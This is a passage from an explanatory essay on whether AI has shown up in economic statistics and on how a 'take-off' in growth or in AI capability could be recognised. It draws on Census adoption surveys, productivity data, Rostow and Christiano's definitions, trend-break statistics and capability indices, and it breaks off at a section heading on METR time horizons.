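Other parts of GDP can make the effect of AI look larger than it is. Spending on data centres counts as investment as soon as companies build them, before anyone has done anything useful with them. Stephen Messer, who runs the AI company Collective[i], echoes Solow's remark in the title of his Fortune commentary, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026). He notes that the largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres, chips and power in 2025, and that growth would look weaker without that spending.

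### How many firms use AI?

The best regular figures on AI use by American firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks and asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so it missed companies that used AI only for accounts or job advertisements. Since then it has covered any business function.

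About 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30 percent did by February 2026 under the new wording. The rewording probably caused most of that jump. But the share then rose to 40.7 percent by early October with the wording unchanged, so use in large firms was also growing.

A year earlier, many people had drawn the opposite conclusion. In September 2025, the asset manager Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use among the largest firms falling from about 14 to 12 percent. Any decline was brief, or the survey was too noisy or narrow to show what was happening. A few months of flat or falling adoption is very weak evidence that a technology has peaked.

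In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order by President Trump. It now asks firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains in the question that this used to be called AI. So far the new wording seems to have had little effect on the results. In the series republished by Kent Applied, the consultancy behind *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. In the first two surveys with the new wording, it was 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

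At that rate, use would double in about 21 months, much more slowly than the systems' capabilities are growing. Other surveys give very different levels because they define use differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) also reports a survey of individuals. The highest figure comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 former participants in its small-business programme, described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

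| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs programme | 86% | August 2026 |

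Someone can honestly report that a fifth of American businesses use AI or that nearly all do. The Goldman Sachs figure is a poor guide to other small businesses, since owners who join a training programme are probably keener than average to try new tools. None of the figures measures how much people use AI. The Census survey counts a company as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question in two weeks.

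### From use to output

Businesses can also use AI without reorganising their work around it. Only 15 percent of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among those using it, 84 percent reported no change in their workforce because of AI, while 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added some. Many of these businesses may be at the same stage as the Taftville mill, which had a new source of power but kept its old way of working.

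The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies whether AI has had any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent said yes, the same share as a year before. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 27 to 40 percent over that year. The effect on earnings could also have grown without changing the 37 percent, because that figure includes every company that reported an effect, however small. A company whose gain from AI grew from 0.1 to 10 percent of its earnings would count the same in both years.

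In software, much of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and getting products to users. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Clark's figure, that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as before, therefore doesn't measure how much more useful software the company makes.

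When AI speeds up only one part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less. Suppose that programmers spend 36 percent of the time a release takes writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, testing, and fixing problems. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can make 30 percent more releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56 percent more. These shares are invented to fit the 30 percent increase, and some of the extra code may be worse. Either way, users gain only if someone wants the additional software.

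### Productivity and jobs

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the US economy, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so productivity rose by about 0.9 percent during the quarter. It was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

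That is higher than the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019. But the average since the end of 2019 is 2.2 percent, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those years. The latest year fits a trend that began before ChatGPT, so the speed-up is weak evidence that AI has had an effect.

The figures also keep changing after publication. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter productivity growth at 1.4 percent, and three months later the bureau raised this to 2.1 percent. Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025, which raised measured productivity without any change in output. Anyone who wants to know how AI affected productivity last quarter may have to wait years for a reliable number.

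Employment figures give no sign that machines are replacing most workers. US employers had 7.5 million job openings in September 2026, slightly more than in August, and dismissed 1.6 million people, about as many as the month before. Young people in some occupations may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement, and labour market totals could easily hide a loss confined to one age group in a few occupations.

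Any gains are also slow to reach wages. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter, half as fast as productivity. Workers' share of economic output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have contributed, but the share was falling long before generative AI. People who judge the economy by their pay will notice less change than those who look at output.

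### Does AI have to be slow too?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to spread over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the applications companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. They argue that faster progress in methods does not make hospitals or courts change their procedures any faster. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

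Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" does not imply that it will hardly matter. They accept that the total change may be very large but expect institutions to have time to adapt.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a similar case in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026). During several weeks off for his wedding, he used AI only for searches and a pretty seating chart. He calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" because it has barely touched family, food, transport or entertainment. Earlier industrial revolutions gave people cheap clothes, indoor plumbing and sewing machines, which were hard to overlook, but a patient prescribed a new drug may never learn that AI helped to discover it.

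Lambert thinks we are in the first five years of a 50-year process, after which the average American's home, appliances and relationships may still look much as they do now. But he also writes that AI already is, or will very soon be, as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which he puts at about half of the US economy. By Hulten's rule, saving 10 percent on half of all costs would raise productivity by 5 percent. So people's homes could change little while the statistics change a lot, and it would be a mistake to predict one from the other.

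Lambert worries most about the period in between, which he compares to "Engels' pause", the decades from 1790 to 1840 when British workers' wages stagnated while output per person grew. The comparison fits the recent fall in workers' share of output, though by Crafts's figures British output per person also grew slowly for most of those decades. Lambert fears that people who see others getting rich from AI will turn against it and stop its development, as happened with nuclear power in the United States.

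The main argument for a faster spread is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work needed to adopt it. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" that would use a company's existing email, documents and software as a new employee does. The company would not need to rebuild its procedures first. Aschenbrenner expected many firms to get little from weaker systems before then, so the economic effect might come as a jump.

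If he is right, slow adoption today is poor evidence about adoption in three years. AI agents can already write much of the software that connects a model to a company's records, which used to be expensive. But a hospital still has to decide who is responsible when the system is wrong. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, coding got faster but the other steps in producing software still caused delays, even though AI should be easiest to adopt in the software industry. A drop-in worker would have to take over those steps as well.

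Messer expects AI to show up in productivity figures within five to eight years, compared with about 15 for computers, because he thinks each technology spreads faster than the last. He says his company's customers fix problems with AI in weeks instead of years. But those customers chose to buy an AI product, and he has a business interest in a short delay.

Others argue that large changes are already certain even if AI stops improving. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has often said that companies would need years to absorb the models they already have. Three quarters of American firms do not yet use AI, so existing models clearly have unused potential. But that potential may stay unused, just as the United States built far fewer nuclear power stations than engineers knew how to build.

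### Small effect or late effect?

Measured productivity can stay flat either because a technology has little to offer or because it has barely begun to spread. The table applies Hulten's rule to two imaginary economies, multiplying the possible gain by the share firms have already achieved.

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all costs in tasks AI can help with | 2% | 20% |
| Saving on those tasks | 30% | 30% |
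| Share of the possible gain achieved so far | 100% | 10% |
| Gain in total productivity so far | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Gain still to come | none | 5.4% |

Total productivity has risen by 0.6 percent in both economies, so even accurate measurement of it could not distinguish them. Firms in economy B are probably still spending on reorganisation, so the J-curve could make their measured productivity lower than that of firms in economy A, even though their remaining gains are nine times as large as their gains so far.

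Real productivity figures are also noisy. Suppose productivity growth varies randomly by about one percentage point from year to year around a known trend. If AI added a full point to growth each year, statisticians would need about four years of data to be reasonably sure of it. A gain of 1.5 percent spread over ten years adds only 0.15 points a year, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 180 years. A long stretch of growth that stays on trend can therefore rule out a large effect that has already arrived, but not a small or late one.

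We would learn more from firms that have finished reorganising. In economy A such a firm gains about 0.6 percent and then stops improving, while in economy B it gains about 6 percent. Researchers would have to compare these firms with similar ones that started later to see whether the gains keep growing with each year of use. The comparison is difficult because well-run companies tend to adopt new technology early and would have done better anyway. A company could provide more convincing evidence by introducing AI in some randomly chosen offices a few years before the others.

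Firms' plans provide a second clue. In the survey data behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of firms were already using AI, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Such plans have recently been quite accurate. TechInformed (2026) reports a government study in which just over 20 percent of firms expected in late 2025 to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. If firms stopped planning to adopt AI, and those that had fully reorganised still gained almost nothing, a small effect would become the better explanation.

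Looking at industries separately would also help. In the 1920s nearly every branch of manufacturing sped up, as expected from a technology they all used. AI should show up first where people work mostly with text, numbers and code. If productivity jumped in law, finance and software but stayed flat in construction, AI would be a more likely cause than if every industry improved equally at once, which could reflect a strong economy.

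Anyone who explains a flat figure by delay should also say how long the delay can last, because otherwise no figure could count against the explanation. Messer's five to eight years, counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, end between late 2027 and late 2030. Lambert's 50-year forecast is little help to anyone deciding what to do now, but he also expects agents to improve rapidly within 18 months and make AI as basic to knowledge work as electricity. By the spring of 2028, it should be clear whether offices still treat AI as optional.

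## What is a take-off point, and can it be recognised as it happens?

A take-off point is the date when something starts to grow faster than before, in a way that lasts and feeds itself. Fast growth alone is not enough, because it may have been just as fast for decades or may stop next year. Anyone who announces a take-off is therefore making a claim about the future as well as the present. The term comes from economics, where people have argued about it since the 1950s, and AI researchers have since given it several other meanings.

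### Rostow's take-off

W. W. Rostow first defined the take-off in 1952 as "an increase in the volume and productivity of investment" that leads to lasting growth in income per head, according to the textbook chapter *Historical growth modelling*. In a 1956 article he set three conditions. Investment had to rise from 5 percent of national income or less to more than 10 percent, at least one large manufacturing industry had to grow rapidly, and the country's politics and institutions had to let that growth spread. *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1960) dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, those of France and the United States to the decades before 1860, and Japan's to the last quarter of the 19th century.

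A common calculation of the 1950s shows why the investment share seemed so important. If a country needs $3.50 of new capital to produce an extra dollar of output each year, its growth rate is its investment share divided by 3.5. Investing 5 percent of income gives growth of 1.4 percent a year, and investing 10 percent gives 2.9 percent. If the population grows by 1.4 percent a year, income per head stays flat at the lower investment share and doubles in about 50 years at the higher one.

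But this calculation also makes the test nearly circular, since a high investment share is then another way of describing fast growth. Rostow (1959), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, an article with the same title as his later book, called this definition of take-off "essentially tautological". He thought a take-off differed from earlier industrial booms because its growth could survive shocks. An economy had to lose markets or see an industry decline, move its investment elsewhere and start growing again. He allowed about two decades for a take-off because an economy needs that long to show such resilience. On this definition, nobody can be sure of a take-off in its first few years, however good the statistics are.

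Rostow's own attempt to recognise take-offs as they happened shows how easy it is to misjudge them. In 1960 he wrote that India and China had begun their take-offs during the 1950s. China was then in a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and most economists date its long boom from the reforms that began in 1978. Income per head in India grew by little more than 1 percent a year until about 1980. In the essay *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, written in the 1980s, Rostow argued that the best measure of modernisation was how much of the available technology a country had absorbed, and that both countries had sophisticated industries despite their low incomes. His dates look better by that measure, but few people in either country would have noticed a take-off in their incomes.

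In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963), an economist who helped develop national income statistics, made the more basic objection that Rostow had not spelled out which features set modern growth apart from older kinds. Kuznets suggested several, including sustained growth of output per head while the population also grows, and the movement of workers into industry and cities. He also compared Rostow's dates with the available national accounts and did not find the sharp rise in investment that the theory required. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that most economic historians now describe even Britain's growth as a gradual acceleration. Missing records can make a gradual start look sudden, because the statistics for many countries begin only after their industry has started growing.

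Rostow replied that his critics had focused on the wrong part of the theory. In his later essay he insisted that higher investment was at least as much a result of growth in the leading industries as its cause. If so, the investment share rises late, and an observer would do better to watch particular industries, such as cotton in Britain or railways in Germany. The economist Robert Solow had asked him to state the rules and starting conditions that produce a take-off. Rostow named some, such as a minimum of roads, railways and other infrastructure, but admitted that in one sense the problem might have no solution, because growth also depends on politics and society. An observer who followed his advice in 1790 would have seen cotton booming but could not have calculated whether the boom would spread.

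### What AI researchers mean by take-off

In AI, "take-off" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, or from modest economic importance to dominance. Researchers have mostly argued about how long this will take. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured take-off from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when it greatly surpasses all of humanity. He called a take-off fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He expected the pace to depend on the effort and skill put into improving the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement also increases the effort available for the next.

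In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead of intelligence. He calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. To double in four years, output must grow by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades.

Suppose growth rises from 3 percent to 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent in successive years and keeps accelerating. Output more than doubles over the last four of those years, before it doubles in any single year, so the take-off is slow in Christiano's sense. If growth instead stays at 3 percent for three years, reaches 10 percent in the fourth and then jumps to 100 percent, the take-off is fast. Even the slow take-off would be much quicker than anything in economic history. It would also start earlier than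 a fast one, so people who expect a slow take-off expect AI to have larger economic effects in the near future.

Christiano expects a slow take-off mainly because, before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will probably build a slightly weaker one that is already very useful. People who expect a fast take-off often point to human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans built cities and went to the moon, so a small improvement in the right place might make an enormous difference. But evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas companies have a strong incentive to sell each intermediate version of their AI.

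This disagreement affects what an observer can learn from economic figures. If AI has little effect on output for another few years, it becomes less likely that a slow take-off will begin soon. A fast take-off remains possible, because people who expect one think little has to happen beforehand. Someone who thinks AI will never matter much would also expect it to have had little effect by then.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the tasks people are paid for, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His central estimate, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was about three years. He measured what AI could do, whether or not firms had adopted it, so a take-off in his sense could be nearly over before it appeared in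 economic output. He also thought that AI would need another 1 to 12 months to go from matching professionals at nearly all mental work to far surpassing them. Bostrom would call most of that range a moderate take-off.

These definitions measure different things, so the same history can count as a take-off under one and not under another. Imagine a year in which AI can do a quarter of all tasks by value, but firms use it for only 5 percent. World output grows by 4 percent. AI systems write most of the code for their successors, but people still direct the research, and no system matches people at every task.

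| Meaning of take-off | Has it begun in this imaginary year? |
|---|---|
| Altman in 2025: researchers use AI tools to build better AI | Yes |
| Davidson: AI could do 20 percent of tasks | Yes |
| Bostrom: a machine reaches human-level general intelligence | No |
| Christiano: output doubles in four years, then in one | Neither doubling has happened, and at 4 percent growth one takes 18 years |
| Rostow: growth becomes a country's normal condition | Yes, in the 19th century for several countries |

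Two people could agree on every fact about this year and still disagree about whether a take-off is under way. They could settle the disagreement by saying which quantity they mean and how fast it would have to grow to count as a take-off.

### Why an exponential curve has no take-off point

An exponential curve has the same doubling time at every date, so the place where its graph seems to bend upwards does not mark a take-off. Many people use that bend to date one, but its position on an ordinary graph depends on where the graph ends.

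Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph that runs to year 10, with an axis that ends at 1,024, the line stays in the bottom tenth until about year 6.7 and then seems to shoot up. A graph that runs to year 20 needs an axis that ends at about a million. The line now stays in the bottom tenth until about year 16.7, and the rise in year 7 that stood out on the first graph is too small to see.

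When a quantity that doubles at a steady rate is plotted on a linear scale, the line leaves the bottom tenth of the graph about 3.3 doublings before the end, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If the quantity doubles every four months, a graph that ends today will show it taking off about 13 months ago. People who looked at such a graph last year and people who look next year will each conclude that the boom began about a year before they looked. If the quantity doubles every five years, the apparent take-off is always about 17 years ago.

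A logarithmic axis removes this illusion by turning the curve into a straight line. If the growth rate rose, the line becomes steeper from the date it rose, whatever the scale of the axis. For example, an economy whose growth rises from 3 to 6 percent a year doubles every 12 years instead of every 23. This change in slope is a trend break, and a take-off point in an exponential series requires at least that.

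### Curves that look alike at first

Growth that feeds itself strongly enough does more than stay exponential. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If Q is the quantity, t is time and a is a constant:

exponential: dQ/dt = aQ

hyperbolic: dQ/dt = aQ², so that Q = 1/(a(t* − t))

Here t* is the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. If that date is 40 years away, the quantity doubles after 20 years, then after another 10, then 5, then 2.5. Real quantities can't become infinite, so something has to slow the growth before then.

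In a famous example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They had a plausible mechanism, since more people could produce more ideas for feeding still more people. But the growth rate peaked at about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and has more than halved since. Even so, population fell below the curve only in the 1990s.

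Hyperbolic growth has no natural take-off point either, because its growth rate rises from the beginning. In the 40-year example, the rate is 2.5 percent a year at the start, 5 percent after 20 years, 10 percent after 30 and 20 percent after 35. Observers could define take-off as the moment growth passes 10 percent, but nothing special happens then.

Such a curve counts as a slow take-off under Christiano's test. With eight years left until t*, output takes four years to double, and with two years left, it takes one. The four-year doubling therefore ends two years before the first one-year doubling begins, whatever the value of a. The curve is smooth and passes the test, even though the time from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling is only seven years.

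Growth can also follow an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a limit. On the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. At 1 percent of the limit, the growth rate is still 99 percent of what it would be without a limit, and at 10 percent of the limit, it is still 90 percent. The table compares three curves that start at 1 and double in the first five years.

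| Year | S-curve with a limit of 20 | Exponential | Hyperbola that ends in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 16.0 | – |
| 30 | 16.5 | 64.0 | – |

During the first five years, the exponential and the hyperbola never differ by more than about 6 percent, and the S-curve stays within 1 percent of the exponential. Most social and economic data contain larger errors than that. An observer in year 5 could fit all three curves about equally well, though the S-curve levels off at 20 and the other two have no upper limit. To choose between them, the observer needs a reason from outside the data to expect a limit or a feedback loop.

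### How many results it takes to see a break

A trend break is easier to detect than the eventual shape of a curve, but a few unusually good results can be mistaken for one. Suppose a capability index, which combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score, has long risen by 15 points a year. A new model is released every two months, and its score is typically about 2 points above or below the trend. If the trend then steepens, how soon can anyone tell?

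The usual method is to fit a straight line to the scores since the break and compare its slope with the old one. The fitted slope has a standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically push it from the true value. For n equally spaced scores it is:

standard error = σ / (Δ × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

Here σ is the typical scatter of the scores (2 points) and Δ is the time between models (a sixth of a year). The square root comes from summing the squared distances between each date and the middle date. Scores far from the middle date count for more because they determine the line's slope more precisely.

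With four models, n(n² − 1)/12 is 5, and the standard error is 2/(1/6 × 2.24), or about 5.4 points a year. If the trend has doubled to 30 points a year, the difference of 15 is 2.8 standard errors. Researchers often require about 2, because chance produces a difference that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20. The last two columns of the table show how many standard errors a large and a small speed-up would average.

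| Models since the break | Months from first to last | Standard error of the slope | Trend rises from 15 to 30 | Trend rises from 15 to 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 12 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 16 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

An observer can detect a doubling of the pace after half a year, while an increase of 30 percent takes seven or eight models and at least a year. Even then the observer may miss it, because these figures are averages and a true difference of 2.0 standard errors will fall short of the threshold about half the time. The observer detects a true difference of 2.8 standard errors about four times in five, so a cautious person would wait for a ninth model before concluding that a 30 percent speed-up had not happened.

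A smaller speed-up takes longer to detect, but not proportionally longer. The standard error falls roughly as 1/n^1.5, where n is the number of models, so detecting a speed-up half as large takes only about 1.6 times as many models.

All these figures assume that the observer knows the old slope and the date of the break, and that the errors in the scores are independent. Real observers know less, and if they had to estimate the old slope from eight earlier models, the smaller speed-up would stand out by only 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.4, because both slopes would be uncertain. The reduction is smaller when the earlier record is long.

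Choosing the date of the break is a bigger problem. Most people start to suspect a break after seeing impressive results, and then measure the new trend from just before those results. If someone tested 20 possible dates, and the tests were independent and each had a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but an observer who searches for a date still needs stronger evidence than one who knew it in advance.

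Models can also share errors. Two models from one company may both do unusually well because they were trained for the same benchmarks. If each pair of consecutive models shared the same error, the standard error with eight models would be about 2.6 points a year instead of 1.9.

More frequent releases help only a little. If twice as many models appeared over the same 14 months, the standard error would fall by somewhat less than 30 percent, and by even less if the additional models were near copies of the others. Even an observer who is certain of a trend break can't yet call it a take-off, because the formula only describes growth since the break. It doesn't show whether growth will stay faster, or whether the speed-up came from AI improving itself or from companies buying more computers.

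### How economists recognised past breaks

Growth in US labour productivity slowed sharply in the early 1970s and sped up again in the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compares what economists believed at the time with what the data later showed. In hindsight, trend growth was about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s, 1.5 percent in the 1970s, and nearly 3 percent again from the late 1990s.

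The shifts in productivity growth were large, but growth also varied about as much from year to year. Edge and colleagues tested whether productivity growth in business outside farming had a single break between 1948 and 2003. If there had been no break, chance would have produced a result that strong about one time in ten, which is too often for many researchers to accept it as proof. When they included farming, the chance fell to about one in a hundred. So even half a century of data left some doubt about breaks that most economists consider real.

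Breaks in productivity are also harder to see than breaks in the imaginary index, because the effects of a bad year last. In the model of productivity that Edge and colleagues use, a bad year leaves productivity permanently lower than it would have been, whereas one disappointing AI model does not lower the next one's score on the index. An observer of productivity therefore has to average the yearly growth rates, and the error in that average falls only with the square root of the number of years. As a result, a shift as large as the yearly variation takes about four years to detect, as in the earlier example of AI's effect on productivity, and a shift half as large takes 16.

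In practice, economists took a similar time to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 percent in early 1970 and lowered its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Academic economists began to agree that growth had slowed only in the late 1970s, and George Perry, a well-known expert, was still very optimistic in 1977. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed "five years or so" to grasp how large the slowdown was.

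The speed-up of the 1990s took about as long to recognise. The table shows three sources' estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, published each January or February.

| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
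| Survey of Professional Forecasters (average) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In early 1997, when the speed-up had probably already begun, all three estimates were at or below their 1995 level. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1 percent that year, the average for the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon, a leading expert on productivity, raised his estimate from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 in 2000 and 2.5 in 2003.

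These economists' view fit the data they had. In January 1997 official figures showed that productivity had grown by only 0.7 percent in 1996. Statisticians raised this estimate to 1.3 percent a year later and 2.5 percent a year after that. In late 1999 they changed how they measured GDP, which raised measured growth for many past years. Someone who said in 1997 that productivity was taking off would have been right, but the published evidence was against them.

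Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If forecasters believe the trend is 1.2 percent and productivity then grows by 2.5 percent, they raise their estimate by 0.115 × 1.3 = 0.15 percentage points and treat the rest of the surprise as noise. After a permanent shift in the trend, forecasters who follow this rule recognise 46 percent of the change within five years, half in almost six years, and 71 percent within ten, assuming no further noise or revisions.

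A faster rule is not obviously better. When Edge and colleagues nearly doubled the 0.115, the estimated trend fell from 2.8 percent in 1974 to 1.3 percent in 1975, rose to 1.9 percent in 1977, then fell to 0.9 percent in 1980. The estimate reflected the slowdown quickly but also moved with every recession and recovery. Similarly, a person who identifies each break early will usually also report some that never happened.

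Better data would have solved only part of the problem. When Edge and colleagues applied their rule to figures that statisticians had revised by 2004, the estimated trend in 1997 was 1.7 percent instead of 1.0. But by 2000 it had risen only to 1.9 percent, well below the nearly 3 percent that hindsight suggests. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) also find that data revisions, which typically come several years late, add to the uncertainty about US productivity, but that economists change their minds about a trend mostly because of how productivity grows afterwards.

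Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella combine many economic series in one model and report that it detects shifts in long-run growth reliably and in good time, using only the data available at each date. Several series together should give a clearer signal than one, since part of the noise in each cancels out. But they developed the model after the US growth slowdown they use it to study, and it is easier to build a good detector for a break that has already happened. Detecting the next break would be a fairer test.

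People also can't easily tell from how investors and employers behave whether a break has occurred. In a simulated economy, Edge and colleagues found that if everyone recognises a rise in productivity growth at once, long-term interest rates jump, and investment and employment fall sharply. If people recognise it gradually, interest rates rise slowly, and investment and employment boom, as happened in the late 1990s. In this model, low long-term interest rates are evidence that investors do not yet believe in faster growth, but it may already have begun.

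These delays apply to changes of one or two percentage points. Once a take-off of the size Christiano describes had reached output, the 19 percent annual growth needed to double world output in four years would stand out in a single year's figures, even after large revisions. Its early stages, when growth had risen from 3 to 4 percent, could easily be mistaken for a few years of strong ordinary growth.

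The speed-up of the 1990s also did not last. Professional forecasters' average estimate of trend productivity growth reached 2.6 percent in early 2004, the highest since 1995, but productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. The speed-up was a real break in the trend, but not a take-off. Under the rule that describes forecasters well, someone who started from an estimate of 2.6 percent would still have put the trend at about 2.1 percent after five years of 1.5 percent growth.

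## Has AI development passed a take-off point?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the strongest public evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. The evaluation group estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because the company used AI in its research. If that is right and the faster pace lasts, one company has passed a take-off point. METR measured the pace with an index of test scores, but most of its evidence about the cause is secret.

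### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Researchers can't follow AI progress for long with a single benchmark, because older models fail nearly every question and newer ones soon answer nearly all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, explains that the index uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Examiners use the same theory to compare students who took different exams. A common form is:

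expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. The table shows the scores four models would get on three benchmarks if *a* were 0.1.

| Model's capability | Benchmark of difficulty 130 | Difficulty 150 | Difficulty 170 |
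|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 180 | 99% | 95% | 73% |

When capability on the index rises from 160 to 180, scores rise by only 4 percentage points on the easiest benchmark but by 46 on the hardest. Someone who followed only the easiest benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped. The index avoids this error as long as some models have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks. But its units are arbitrary, so a company whose index scores rise twice as fast as another's isn't necessarily improving its models' usefulness twice as fast.

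In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. The change came around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. AI systems did little AI research then, so the faster progress probably came from a new training method people had developed, which makes it weak evidence of self-reinforcing growth.

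Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It also includes Epoch's public data, but so few results link the two sets that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. To look for a speed-up, Anthropic divides the slope of the later scores by the slope of the earlier ones. A result of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast.

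### How METR measures time horizons

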